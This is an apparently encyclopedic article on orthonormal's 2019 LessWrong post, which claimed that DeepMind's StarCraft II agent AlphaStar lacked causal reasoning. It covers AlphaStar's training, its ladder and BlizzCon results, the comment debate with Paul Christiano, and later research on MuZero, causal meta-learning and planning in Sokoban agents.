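# Orthonormal's 2019 LessWrong post on AlphaStar and progress towards AGI

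## AlphaStar and what the post claimed about it

AlphaStar is a program built to play the strategy video game StarCraft II by DeepMind, the London artificial intelligence laboratory of Google's parent company. In 2019 it reached Grandmaster, the top league of the game's public ranking, and DeepMind published the result in *Nature*. A few days later, a writer called orthonormal assessed AlphaStar on LessWrong, a forum whose members have long been interested in advanced AI. Orthonormal praised it as progress in reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a system by trial and error to choose actions that earn more reward, but denied that it was much progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most intellectual work that people can do. In *AlphaStar*, orthonormal (2019) said the program lacked causal reasoning, which roughly means working out what an action would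 cause, including in situations never met before.

### The game

In a standard match of StarCraft II, two players start at different places on a map, each with a small base and a few workers. The workers gather minerals and gas, which the player spends on more workers, buildings, an army and research into better technology. A player who loses every building loses the game. Soldiers are useful immediately, while investment in the economy takes minutes to show results, so a player who puts too much into the economy early may lose to an early attack, or "rush". Each player picks one of three races, the human Terran or the alien Protoss or Zerg, each with its own units, buildings and style of play. Much of the map stays hidden, and players see enemy units only where friendly units can see them, so they have to scout an opponent's buildings or army to choose a response. No strategy is best against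 all others, and DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the January blog post that introduced the program, compares the game to rock-paper-scissors in this respect. Both players act at the same time, directing up to hundreds of units in real time. The *Nature* paper, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019), puts the number of possible choices at each step at about $10^{26}$, with thousands of actions in a game of around ten minutes.

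### How DeepMind trained AlphaStar

The core of AlphaStar is a policy, the rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does. Here the rule is a neural network with 139 million adjustable weights, of which 55 million are necessary during play, and each race has its own. The network receives a list of units and their properties instead of the pixels on a screen, and it carries a memory of the game so far. Its output is a probability for each possible action, which Vinyals and colleagues write as

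$$\pi(a_t \mid s_t, z),$$

where $a_t$ is the action at step $t$, $s_t$ is everything the agent has observed and done up to that step, and $z$ is an optional summary of a human strategy. To cope with so many options the network assembles an action in pieces: what kind of action to take (move, attack, build), which units should carry it out, where, and how long to wait before looking at the game again.

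Training began with imitation learning, in which a policy learns to copy recorded human behaviour. The team used 971,000 replays by players from the top 22% of the ranking. At each step, they gave the network the situation the human had faced and adjusted its weights to make the human's action more probable. They then trained it further on 16,000 winning games at a much higher rating. The summary $z$, also taken from the replays, records the first 20 units and buildings a player made and the units, buildings and upgrades that appeared over the whole game, so that one network could learn many human styles and play any of them on request. Imitation learning alone produced agents with an average rating of 3,699, above 84% of human players.

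Reinforcement learning came next. The agent played full games against other agents and received +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. A single number after thousands of actions gives little information about which actions helped, so a second function learned to predict the result from the middle of the game, and the algorithm made actions more likely when they led to better results than predicted. During training, this second function also received information about the opponent's side of the game. The agent didn't use the function in real matches.

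AlphaStar's training used human data throughout. It penalized an agent whenever its action probabilities strayed from those of the imitation policy, and sometimes gave the main agents extra reward for following a strategy $z$ drawn from a human game. This kept agents from abandoning strategies that are hard to learn by trial and error in a game this large. For example, a policy that has learned to fight well with ground units wins less when it builds some aircraft and uses them clumsily, so without human data it would stop building aircraft long before it could find by chance the thousands of well-chosen steps that make them worth having.

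That left the choice of opponents. An agent that trains only against its latest self can go from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, getting better at each moment and never getting anywhere. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), a second blog post under the same title that came out with the paper in October, describes this forgetting as the best-known drawback of self-play. DeepMind's remedy was league training, a form of self-play in which many agents train against one another and some exist only to find the others' weaknesses. Twelve agents trained at a time, and at intervals each added a frozen copy of itself to the league as a permanent opponent, until the league held almost 900 players. The twelve had different jobs:

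- Three main agents, one per race, had to beat everybody. They spent about half their games on past members of the league, 35% on current main agents, and the rest on old opponents they had forgotten how to beat and on past exploiters.
- Three main exploiters played only against the main agents. When one of them could beat all three in more than 70% of games, or ran out of time, the system stored a copy and set the exploiter back to the imitation policy, from which it went looking for another weakness.
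- Six league exploiters searched for strategies that the whole league had no answer to. They too went back to the imitation policy now and then.

A main agent did not meet past opponents evenly. Agent $A$ drew opponent $B$ with probability

$$\frac{f(P[A \text{ beats } B])}{\sum_C f(P[A \text{ beats } C])}, \qquad f(x) = (1-x)^p,$$

where the sum runs over all candidate opponents $C$ and $p$ is a positive number that sets how sharply the draw favours hard opponents. Opponents that $A$ always beats drop out. With $p = 2$, for instance, an opponent that wins half its games against $A$ comes up 25 times as often as one that wins a tenth of them. The point is to stop an agent from living with a rare but fatal weakness because its average is good. The league ran for 44 days, with 32 of Google's specialised chips and 16,000 simultaneous matches for each of the twelve agents.

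AlphaStar's network turns observations directly into the next action, without explicitly searching ahead. Programs for chess and Go commonly use tree search, which chooses a move by examining possible moves, the replies to them, the replies to those, and so on. DeepMind's own AlphaGo started from a policy learned from human games, much like AlphaStar, but used that policy to guide a tree search. Vinyals and colleagues describe AlphaStar as "model-free", meaning that it does not try out actions in a model of the game before taking them. They count this as an advantage, because a search is only as good as the model it runs on.

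The team ran ablations, experiments that add or remove one component at a time, to measure what each component contributed. These used a reduced setting with one map, only Protoss against Protoss, and a cap on training steps. The scores are Elo ratings, a scale from chess. A bot that never acts scores 0, and StarCraft II's built-in "very easy" and "elite" bots score 418 and 603.

| Training set-up | Elo |
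|---|---|
| RL with no human data | 149 |
| Imitation only, no RL | 936 |
| RL starting from the imitation policy | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for straying from that policy | 1,400 |
| The same, with human strategies $z$ | 1,540 |
| The same, with main exploiters in the league | 1,693 |
| The same, with league exploiters as well | 1,824 |

Without human data, the agent finished well below the "very easy" bot. Exploiters added 284 points to agents that were already strong. In a separate comparison relevant to forgetting, plain self-play reached 1,519, close to the 1,540 of the mixture DeepMind used. But it averaged only a 46% win rate against its most difficult past version, compared with 71% for the mixture.

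### From the first matches to the post

AlphaStar first beat a professional player on 12 December 2018, when it won 5–0 against Dario "TLO" Wünsch, according to *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019). TLO specialised in Zerg but played these games as Protoss. On 19 December, a version with more training beat Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, one of the ten strongest Protoss players, also 5–0. DeepMind kept both results secret until a live broadcast on 24 January 2019. In that broadcast, MaNa won a game against a prototype that, unlike the earlier versions, had to move a camera to see different parts of the map.

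This early AlphaStar played only Protoss against Protoss, on a single map, and many viewers attributed its wins to inhuman speed. Korzekwa reviewed the replays and mostly agreed. In every game it won against MaNa, AlphaStar had at least one five-second stretch of combat at close to 500 precise actions per minute or more. Professionals in combat tended to peak at 200 to 350.

The version that went online in the summer played all three races, used a camera, and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds. On 10 July 2019 Blizzard Entertainment, the game's publisher, announced in *DeepMind Research on Ladder* that European players could opt in to being matched with it on the "ladder", the public ranking system. AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts and did not learn from these games. The anonymity lasted for about 50 games. According to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players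 at Strategy Game StarCraft II*, players noticed three accounts with exactly the same number of games over a similar period, and then saw actions in the replays that a human could hardly perform. DeepMind spread the remaining games over several accounts. The discovery let players study AlphaStar's games and publish breakdowns of them. orthonormal, who had watched a lot of StarCraft II, cites these breakdowns as background to the post.

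By then the agents on the ladder had trained in the league for 27 days and ranked in the top 0.5% of players. The final agents, after 44 days of training, reached ratings of 6,275 as Protoss, 6,048 as Terran and 5,835 as Zerg. All three are Grandmaster ratings, and they put AlphaStar above 99.8% of the roughly 90,000 ranked players on the European server. Vinyals and colleagues published the paper online on 30 October 2019, and the post followed within days, in early November.

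### The argument of the post

The post opens with praise for AlphaStar. Orthonormal thinks that getting reinforcement learning to work at all in so vast a space of situations took breakthroughs beyond those needed for Go and the old Atari video games. A StarCraft II player interacts with the game only by selecting spots and pressing keys, and a system that learned only in those terms would be overwhelmed. AlphaStar must have had a rich enough stock of potential concepts to learn things like "construct building P", "attack unit Q" or "stay out of the range of unit R", which orthonormal calls "new and worth celebrating".

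The criticism concerns the "strategy" in "real-time strategy". It comes as running prose, but it breaks down into four premises and a conclusion.

1. AlphaStar executes a few strong plans and barely reacts to its opponents. It has some solid openings for each race and fantastic control of its units, but the replays look neither creative nor especially responsive. It has no decent answer to strategies that did not arise in its training, and it is poor at building up the branching plans ("if I scout this, I do that") that a high-level Zerg player in particular cannot do without.

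2. The cause is that nothing in AlphaStar represents the thought "if I did X then they could do Y". A human player who has that thought switches to a better plan, X′, before anyone has punished X. In the league, some agent first has to come upon Y and start winning with it, and then agents that do X′ replace the agents that do X.

3. To cover the strategies that humans explore, this process would need too much computing. Each branch of move and countermove has to turn up in actual games between agents before the league can learn from it, and orthonormal suggests that the bill for as much exploration as humans manage could exceed what even DeepMind could afford.

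4. The limit belongs to known RL architectures in general. They could never achieve "genuine causal reasoning". At best they could produce something that executes the same policy as an agent that had reasoned, and they would get there only by an expensive process of evolving away from inferior strategies at every step down the tree.

The conclusion is that causal reasoning is "the biggest known unknown on the way to AGI".

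Two of the post's examples show how the second premise is meant to explain the first. One example is that the league's Zerg agents fell back on early attacks, which are easy to defend against if expected, because good Zerg play depends so heavily on reacting. The Terran and Protoss agents therefore never practised against a Zerg that plays for the late game, and so, orthonormal says, they do worse against human Zerg players than against the other races. The other example is building placement, where AlphaStar once walled in its own units. The position of any single building hardly matters, but the overall layout matters a great deal when an attack comes, so it is hard to learn placement from wins and losses one building at a time.

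Orthonormal describes what the league does as "evolving", though each main agent remained a single network whose weights changed after its games, and was not replaced by offspring. Frozen copies of its earlier versions stayed in the league as opponents. The second premise relies on bad plans being corrected through games the agents have played, which fits the paper's description of the training.

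The premises also differ in kind. The first is about what AlphaStar did in its games, and anyone with the replays can check it. The second and third are about one training method and the resources it requires. The fourth extends the point to a whole family of methods, and the post's only support for it is the remark that RL practitioners have known it. The conclusion also depends on AGI requiring causal reasoning, which orthonormal takes for granted. The post defines "genuine causal reasoning" only in the sentence about X and Y.

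orthonormal also made a claim about DeepMind's motives, though none of the four premises depends on it. BBC's *DeepMind AI achieves Grandmaster status at Starcraft 2* quotes David Silver, one of the project's leaders, as saying that the lab "may rest at this point" instead of trying to reach the level of the very best players. orthonormal took this as a sign that DeepMind knew it would need another breakthrough to repeat its success at Go, and had decided to give up while appearing to claim victory.

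The post gives no date or probability for AGI, and it doesn't estimate how long the missing piece might take to find.

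## Whether AlphaStar adapted to its opponents

AlphaStar's game records are mixed evidence for the first premise, that it barely reacts to its opponents. On the European ladder, the final agents won 25 of 30 games as Protoss, 18 of 30 as Terran and 18 of 30 as Zerg. A commenter on the post who had watched all the Grandmaster-level games put its average win rate against grandmasters at 55.25%, and thought AlphaStar was competitive with top players but not "superhuman".

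Totals like these are relevant to the post's claim that the Terran and Protoss agents were weaker against human Zerg players, but they can't show how AlphaStar won. Vinyals and colleagues split the final results by the opponent's race and computed a rating for each pairing that accounts for the opponents' strength.

| AlphaStar's race | Against Protoss | Against Terran | Against Zerg |
|---|---|---|---|
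| Protoss | 11 of 14 (6,196) | 4 of 4 (no rating) | 10 of 12 (6,297) |
| Terran | 4 of 8 (5,991) | 4 of 7 (6,209) | 10 of 15 (5,971) |
| Zerg | 8 of 14 (5,755) | 5 of 10 (5,531) | 5 of 6 (6,500) |

As Protoss, AlphaStar did about as well against Zerg as against anybody. As Terran it won a larger share of its games against Zerg than against the others, though its rating in those games was slightly the lowest of the three. Taken together, the two races won 20 of 27 games against Zerg and 23 of 33 against everyone else. A real weakness could easily hide in samples this small, but these games don't show the one the post describes. (The breakdowns orthonormal had followed came from the summer, when the agents had trained for less time.)

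The ladder was also a fairly easy test. Opponents didn't know whom they were playing, and Vinyals and colleagues note that such conditions do not directly measure how far people could exploit AlphaStar in repeated games. Blizzard had changed the ladder's seven maps a few weeks earlier, and DeepMind did not retrain AlphaStar but played only on the four familiar maps that remained. In Smithsonian Magazine, Dave Churchill, who reviewed the *Nature* paper, says that AlphaStar has to train on any new map, while people adapt much more quickly. He also compares the professionals it had beaten to benchwarmers in the NBA.

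### Trapped units and early attacks

The post's main example of bad play is a Terran game in which AlphaStar surrounded its newly built units with its own factories, trapping them. Terran factories can fly, so AlphaStar could have moved one out of the way. Instead, it destroyed one and began rebuilding it before the units had got out.

One commenter suspected that the agent in the video was the imitation-only agent, which DeepMind had also entered on the ladder. A policy trained only to copy people may not learn to recover from bad situations that people rarely get into. Another commenter matched the video to a replay DeepMind had released and found that the player was the mid-training agent. This matters little for the argument, because that agent's rating was already close to the final agent's. The first commenter conceded that the final agent would probably make the same kind of mistake.

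There were other examples. Terran players often close the entrance to their base with supply depots, which they can lower to let friendly units pass and raise to keep enemies out. In one game AlphaStar built depots at the entrance and raised them when attacked, as people do. But the depots didn't form a complete wall, and it raised them after the enemy had already run inside. Korzekwa, who looked at summer games that players had attributed to AlphaStar, describes agents that blocked themselves into their own bases, crowded into a dangerous bottleneck to reach one well-placed enemy unit, and failed to change tactics that weren't working. The last of these is the best independent support for the first premise, because it is a failure to react and not just clumsy building.

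The Zerg agents' early attacks are further evidence. Players who discussed the replays on a StarCraft forum described much the same plan, a heavy push with two kinds of ground unit, the roach and the ravager. When it chose its own strategy, the Zerg agent seems to have had a narrow repertoire. The post's further claim that the other races "never practiced against a solid Zerg" is harder to accept as stated. The human strategies that the main agents practised included late-game units, so the league should have contained at least some Zerg opponents that played past the opening, though this doesn't show how well they played the late game.

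orthonormal also thought the replays didn't look creative, and here professionals disagreed. In DeepMind's October blog post, *AlphaStar*, Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer calls the play "unimaginably unusual" and wonders how much of the game professionals have really explored. Schwimer had advised the project, and DeepMind chose the quotation. A better test is whether professionals copied anything. AlphaStar liked to build more workers than people normally do, apparently as insurance against raids, and in early 2019 players discussed whether it was right. Near the end of 2020 a commenter reported that 1,003 games had since taken place in the GSL, a leading professional competition, and that to the commenter's knowledge nobody had built extra workers for that reason. The idea was new, but the best players evidently didn't think it was good.

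### Scouting

Much of the discussion under the post was about scouting, because a player who can't see what the opponent is building can't react to it. One commenter said AlphaStar noticed approaching armies, moved into position and sent suitable units to meet them, but didn't look at the opponent's buildings. StarCraft players usually mean looking at buildings when they talk about scouting, because buildings reveal a strategy before the army exists.

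The commenter soon withdrew that claim. Oriol Vinyals, who led the research, and the professional player TLO, who had joined the team, had given examples from AlphaStar's games on the Pylon Show, an online programme. In one, AlphaStar checked for a lair, the upgraded Zerg headquarters that unlocks more advanced units. In others, it tried unsuccessfully to hide a building from its opponent. But Vinyals and TLO agreed that AlphaStar was worse at scouting than at other things, and that this made it worse at other strategies too. Another commenter suggested that the problem was instead that AlphaStar didn't know how to change its build in response to what it had seen.

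DeepMind had some evidence that AlphaStar could cope with strategies from outside the league. Vinyals and colleagues trained separate agents, which took no part in the league, on 17 hand-picked strategies. One was the cannon rush, an early attack in which a Protoss player builds gun towers near the enemy's base. The main agents did better against these separate agents as training went on. AlphaStar was less reliable against people. In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (2023), Huang, Wu and colleagues, a Tencent team that built its own StarCraft II agent, examined the released ladder replays and found that AlphaStar rarely scouted effectively. Grandmaster players beat it easily with uncommon strategies, including the cannon rush.

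### The games against Serral

At the start of November 2019, visitors to Blizzard's convention, BlizzCon, queued to play AlphaStar, according to the news item *Take That, Humans!*. Serral, the 2018 world champion and a Zerg player, also played a series against it and lost by four games to one. This was awkward for the post, which had said that AlphaStar "practically never took a game" against the top few players. orthonormal came back with an analysis of the five games:

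- AlphaStar lost the game it played as Terran. It failed to wall off its bases, and it built only units that are good against an early Zerg attack. When Serral's late-game army began destroying these, AlphaStar went on building the same ones until it had lost.
- It won all three games as Protoss, its strongest race, through excellent economic management and unit control that a person could hardly match. It also left gaps between buildings through which Zerg units could get in and kill workers. Against one of Serral's armies it built the wrong units, lost its own army entirely and then barely won with a last push.
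- It won the game as Zerg with a very polished early attack. orthonormal thought that Serral had seen it coming, got cocky, and could have held with safer play.

The Terran game closely fits the post's account, including the guess that no opponent in the league had forced the Terran agent to prepare for a late-game Zerg. But it is only one game, and the analyst was defending a published view. A less committed viewer might give more weight to the three Protoss wins over the world's best-known Zerg player.

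It is also unclear how much Serral's result measures. A commenter pointed out that Serral had no warm-up and was not using his own equipment, and that a streamer who played at the same event under the same handicaps beat AlphaStar 7–3. By the end, the streamer had more or less worked out how to beat it, and the commenter guessed that the streamer would win over 90% of another hundred games. The 7–3 result is better evidence about adaptation than Serral's 1–4, because ten games gave a person time to find a weakness and return to it.

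orthonormal withdrew one claim, the accusation that DeepMind had decided to "throw in the towel" while appearing to have won. A lab that comes back with a stronger version and beats a world champion has not given up. The rest, orthonormal said, still held for the new version.

The accusation had meanwhile started an argument about honesty. One commenter asked whether it was a sign of "information warfare", in which nobody can tell how advanced AI is because researchers' reports serve marketing. Another asked what was misleading, given that DeepMind's blog post stated AlphaStar's exact ranking near the top. The first agreed that the statements were accurate, but thought that if the researchers privately agreed that AlphaStar was weak at strategy, they should have said so as bluntly as orthonormal had. The same commenter granted that this complaint would no longer apply if orthonormal was wrong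 about DeepMind's motives, which turned out to be the case. DeepMind's post also acknowledged that AlphaStar had flaws, quoting the professional player MaNa as saying that he could "still spot some of the system's weaknesses".

### Winning by execution

AlphaStar traps its own units, yet it beat a champion in the matches of December 2018, in large part because of its speed, as Korzekwa's replay analysis shows. Speed explains less about the ladder games. In the summer replays Korzekwa looked at, AlphaStar peaked at about 380 actions per minute, and not during combat. Vinyals and colleagues compared the final agents with human players by "effective" actions, a count that leaves out redundant clicks. As Terran, AlphaStar averaged 183 per minute against 174 for people, and its maximum was 571 against 873. It kept some advantages in precision, and its clicks stay accurate when it acts quickly.

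Vinyals and colleagues also varied the cap on actions in their reduced Protoss-only setting. Halving the cap barely changed the Elo rating, from 1,540 to 1,536, while cutting it to a quarter lowered the rating to 1,419. Removing the cap also lowered the rating, to 1,392. They suggest that an agent free to act faster focuses more on refining small-scale combat and less on learning diverse strategies.

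The machine-learning researcher Alex Irpan had expected far more of AlphaStar, and reviewed those predictions in *Brief Update on AlphaStar Predictions* (2019). In February 2019, Irpan gave AlphaStar about a 55% chance of being able to beat any professional in a best-of-five series within a year, even with limits on its actions. By the time of the review, Irpan had lowered that to about 45%. In July, on hearing that AlphaStar would play on the ladder, Irpan predicted that it would beat everyone there, which was "rather decidedly wrong". DeepMind usually announced things only when it was very confident of the result, so Irpan had taken the ladder announcement as a sign of that confidence, but it meant only that DeepMind thought AlphaStar was worth testing.

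Irpan points out that in chess and Go a program can only become superhuman by finding better moves than people do. StarCraft also rewards carrying moves out well, so a program can win with "subhuman moves executed well", which Irpan considers a fact about the game more than a fault in AlphaStar. If that's right, it weakens the step from the first premise to the second. AlphaStar's training rewarded wins, and as long as good execution brought wins, there was little pressure to learn careful scouting or how to change plans halfway through. Its rigid play is then much weaker evidence of what such training could produce than of what the training required. Korzekwa is similarly unsure whether AI can do long-term planning and balance competing priorities, or whether StarCraft at this level needs less of both than people had assumed.

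### Later StarCraft agents

Huang and colleagues tried to add the missing pressure. Their agent, ROA-Star, keeps AlphaStar's league but has most of its exploiters practise a particular strategy instead of searching freely, because the team found that the exploiters in their own reconstruction of AlphaStar gradually stopped finding weaknesses. ROA-Star also gives every agent a model of its opponent, trained on human replays to infer, from what the agent has seen so far, what the opponent has built, which technologies are under way and where the important buildings are. The model's output becomes part of what the agent observes.

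The same model provides a reward for scouting. Its error at time $t$ is

$$H(t) = -\sum_i y_i^{(t)} \log P_i^{(t)},$$

where $y_i^{(t)}$ is 1 for each description of the opponent that is true and 0 otherwise, and $P_i^{(t)}$ is the probability the model gives it. The agent's reward is the largest fall in this error over the next 30 seconds,

$$r_t = \max\Big(H(t) - \min_{t < t' < t+30\text{s}} H(t'),\ 0\Big).$$

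An agent that sends a unit to look at the right building at the right moment improves the model's guesses and receives a reward equal to the reduction in error. It isn't penalized when the error grows, which tends to happen anyway as a game gets more complicated.

To isolate the effect of opponent modelling, the team trained one AlphaStar-style agent with it and one without, for five days each, and tested both against opponents that each followed a fixed strategy. Opponent modelling raised the win rate from 22% to 52% against a plan built around stalkers, a mobile Protoss unit, and by 6 to 10 percentage points against three other plans. The agent with opponent modelling also varied its first technology building more according to the opponent, which is the "if I scout this, I do that" behaviour that orthonormal had found lacking. With both changes and ten days of training, ROA-Star won 44%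 of its games against its toughest opponent in either league, while the reconstructed AlphaStar won 1%. The reconstruction had much less training than DeepMind's AlphaStar, so the gap probably overstates ROA-Star's advantage.

The team then trained ROA-Star for 50 days and tested it against professionals. Three of them played 20 games each, in two sessions a week apart, and could adapt by studying replays between games. ROA-Star finished 10–10 against Jieshi, 12–8 against Cyan and 10–10 against MacSed. It also went 3–2 against herO, then the second-ranked Protoss player in the world. It led the three 20-game opponents at first, and its win rate fell as they learned how it played, although none found a way to beat it consistently. Huang and colleagues call the agent superhuman, which is generous given that it won 35 of 65 games. All of these games were Protoss against Protoss on a single map,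 so they don't show whether the method would have helped AlphaStar's Zerg play, where the problem was worst, according to the post.

More recent projects use language models and have reported results only against other programs. The best version of the agent in *SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (2025) won 95% of its games against the game's "very hard" built-in AI. In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) had coding agents write StarCraft II programs that play without further help from a model. The best program, written by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, won all 16 of its test games at the highest difficulty, where the built-in AI cheats. But programs the same model had developed against the "elite" AI won at most one game in six at that difficulty. All of these opponents are much weaker than the ones AlphaStar faced. DeepMind's Protoss agent was already beating the elite AI in 96% of games before its reinforcement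 learning began.

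## Whether reinforcement learning can produce causal reasoning

Orthonormal's post implies that AlphaStar may have scouted badly because reinforcement learning can't produce the thought "if I did X then they could do Y". AlphaStar may instead have won enough games without thinking this way. Deciding between these explanations requires knowing what would count as having the thought. In the comments, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked what "genuine causal reasoning" even means.

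### Three meanings of causal reasoning

The loosest meaning of causal reasoning is generalisation, or responding well to situations that never came up in training. Someone can test this in a game by putting the system in a new situation and watching what it does.

Under a stricter definition, a system reasons causally only if it has an internal model of what its actions would lead to and that model affects which action it takes. Wins and losses are poor evidence for such a model, because a large enough stock of habits could produce the same moves, so researchers have to look inside the network.

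The strictest meaning comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who separates questions about association from questions about interventions and counterfactuals. Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning*, explain the difference with exercise $E$, heart health $H$ and age $A$, where age affects both of the others. Among people who happen to exercise for $e$ hours a week, heart health follows

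$$p(H \mid E=e) = \sum_A p(H \mid E=e, A)\, p(A \mid E=e),$$

which partly reflects how old the people who exercise that much tend to be. If somebody could make the whole population exercise for $e$ hours, heart health would instead follow

$$p(H \mid do(E=e)) = \sum_A p(H \mid E=e, A)\, p(A),$$

where the ages are those of the population. A counterfactual question concerns a case that has already happened, such as whether a patient who died of a heart attack would have had a healthier heart if she had exercised more. To answer it, one first has to infer from the death what was particular about this patient, and then work out what the extra exercise would have done for her.

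The post's "If I did X then they could do Y" is a question about an intervention. By Pearl's standards it isn't a hard one, since a reinforcement learning agent constantly acts and sees what follows. An internal model can't matter in itself, because the post concedes that RL could produce something that executes "the same policy" as an agent that had reasoned. Two systems with the same policy make the same moves in every situation, so any opponent who could exploit one could exploit both, and if one could do most intellectual work, so could the other.

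The post's concession about "the same policy" leaves its argument intact only if the policy is the same in situations that training has covered and worse elsewhere. The argument therefore depends on AlphaStar generalising badly. The post attributes this to the lack of an internal model, and argues that more training won't help because playing out every branch is impractical.

### The cost of learning to build a wall

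An invented example shows why random exploration can take so many attempts. Suppose a wall needs three buildings, each building has 50 possible spots, and only one layout closes the gap. An agent that places buildings at random gets it right once in $50^3 = 125{,}000$ attempts on average. A partial wall earns nothing, because enemy units run through the remaining gap, so the agent can't learn from its failures that it was getting close. If each correct building earned its own reward, the agent could find the three spots one at a time, in at most 150 tries.

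Copying people helps a great deal. An agent that places each of the wall's three buildings correctly 60% of the time completes the wall in $0.6^3 = 21.6\%$ of games. That is often enough for RL to reinforce wall-building and improve it, because walls win games. This fits DeepMind's ablations, in which RL without human data did worse than a very easy bot.

But the copying agent has learned where the buildings go without learning what they are for. Its 60% may not carry over to a new map with a differently shaped gap. A player who knows that the wall has to keep units out can check a layout without playing a game, by asking whether any unit could walk through it.

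One commenter explained in much the same way why AlphaStar raised its supply depots too late. The commenter said it had learned what people do with depots, but "it doesn't know why". Good players who raise their depots tend to survive because they have closed the wall first. A policy that copies the raising without the wall relies on a correlation that no longer holds. RL can correct this in principle, since the agent sometimes raises its depots and loses anyway, but AlphaStar executed well enough to win many games despite bad walls.

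All this supports the post's claim that such learning takes a lot of resources, but doesn't show that it is impossible. As another commenter pointed out, evolution also works without foresight, and it eventually produced people, who can reason causally.

### The exchange with Christiano

Christiano thought that causal reasoning "is just another type of computation", which a local search over a network's weights could eventually find. He agreed that this would take a long time if RL had to guide the search. The big questions were how large the network would have to be and whether it could learn by copying instead.

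The main example was AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi. AlphaZero uses tree search to choose its moves and to generate training data. But its policy network can also pick moves without search, and Christiano judged it about as strong at Go as the professional Fan Hui when used this way. It also plays well in parts of the game tree that never appeared in training. Christiano expected a bigger network to do the same in StarCraft, and saw no difference in principle between strategy in Go and in StarCraft.

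orthonormal replied that AlphaZero's designers had written the search in by hand, which left the network free to concentrate on judging positions. Christiano answered that this missed the point, which was about the policy network without the search. orthonormal also agreed that an RL agent could come to reason causally through meta-learning, in which training produces a network that can itself learn new tasks, but thought that current architectures would need a prohibitive amount of computation. For general causal reasoning to emerge in practice, orthonormal still expected that somebody would have to make an architectural advance.

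This is a considerable retreat from the post's "never". It turns the fourth premise into a broader version of the third, which is a claim about cost and so can go out of date.

A new architecture appeared within weeks. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, introduced DeepMind's MuZero, and a commenter asked orthonormal whether it was an advance in causal reasoning. AlphaZero's search needs the rules of the game. MuZero learns a substitute for them, made of three functions:

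$$s^0 = h(o_1, \dots, o_t), \qquad (r^k, s^k) = g(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad (p^k, v^k) = f(s^k).$$

The function $h$ turns past observations into an internal state, $g$ predicts the reward and the next internal state if the player takes action $a^k$, and $f$ predicts good moves and the eventual result from that state. The internal states only have to support correct predictions of moves, results and rewards, so they need not resemble a real board. MuZero then runs a tree search over these states, with 800 simulations per move in board games. It matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi, and beat the best previous model-free agent in 42 of 57 Atari games.

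MuZero represents "if I did X then they could do Y" almost literally, so it is a counterexample to the claim that nothing in RL does. It doesn't settle the dispute with Christiano, because its designers built the search in and training didn't have to discover it. Its Atari results give Christiano some support, because the trained MuZero played well even when it chose moves by its policy network alone. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the policy had learned to "internalise the benefits of search".

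This method still could not handle StarCraft. MuZero's model predicts a single next state for each action, and its designers did not address games with hidden information, such as poker. Commenters also thought that either the number of possible actions or the length of a game would alone rule out ordinary tree search in StarCraft.

### Planning and causal inference without a built-in model

The more direct test of the fourth premise is whether model-free RL, the kind that trained AlphaStar, can produce causal reasoning without having it built in. In January 2019, before the post, Dasgupta and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, published an answer for causal reasoning in Pearl's sense.

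The agent was a small recurrent network, which carries memory from one step to the next. In every episode it faced a new causal graph of five variables, one of them hidden, in which each variable could raise, lower or have no effect on others. The agent had four steps to gather information. Then the environment set one variable to −5, and the agent had to pick the variable that would now be highest. Its reward was the value of the variable it picked. Of the 59,049 possible graphs, the team held out 408 for testing, kept these and relabelled versions of them out of training, and froze the network's weights before the test.

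They ran three versions of the task:

- One agent could only observe. It still earned more than the best possible strategy based on correlations alone, and its advantage came only from cases where the variable set to −5 had causes of its own, which is where correlation misleads.
- Another could set variables itself while gathering information. It beat the observing agent clearly when a hidden common cause was at work, a case that observation generally can't resolve, and only marginally overall.
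- A third had to say which variable would have been highest in the previous step under a different intervention. It did better than the second agent only where the random noise of that particular step decided the answer, which is what one would expect of real counterfactual inference.

So the claim that reinforcement learning can never produce causal reasoning is wrong in Pearl's sense of the term, at least on a small scale. The experiment provides much less evidence about the resources required, because every training task was about causes and effects, and the tasks were tiny next to StarCraft, which doesn't reward causal inference as such.

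Planning has been easier to study in larger networks, especially with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a wrong push can make the level unsolvable. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a recurrent network to play it with no model of the game and no search. After a billion steps, the network solved 99% of test levels, while an agent designed to simulate future steps solved 84%. It had trained on levels with four boxes, and its performance fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven. When the team made it stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, its performance on medium-difficulty levels improved by about 5%, as if it were using the extra steps to plan.

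Guez and colleagues defined planning by such behaviour, so their results are evidence of generalisation. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for the internal model in a network of the same design. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity, to predict whether the agent would later push a box off each square of the board, and in which direction. Together, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The network seemed to extend these routes from both ends at once and to replace ones that didn't work. Its plans improved when it had extra time.

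A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also tested whether changing the agent's plans changed its behavior. They built levels with a short route and a long one, then altered the network's activity to represent a plan to use the long route instead of the short one. When they altered the last layer, the agent took the long route in 98.8% of levels where the plan was for its own movement, and pushed a box along the long route in 80.6% of levels where the plan was for the box. With random changes of similar size, the rates were 27.8% and 4.1%. This is good evidence that the agent acts on its plans.

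*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that in a retrained version the benefit of thinking time emerged within the first 70 million steps. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) traces the plans to particular channels of the network, whose activity represents the tendency of the agent or a box to move in a given direction. It is unclear how far this applies to StarCraft, because Sokoban has no opponent and no hidden information, and the network's layout matches the board square by square. Bush and colleagues leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

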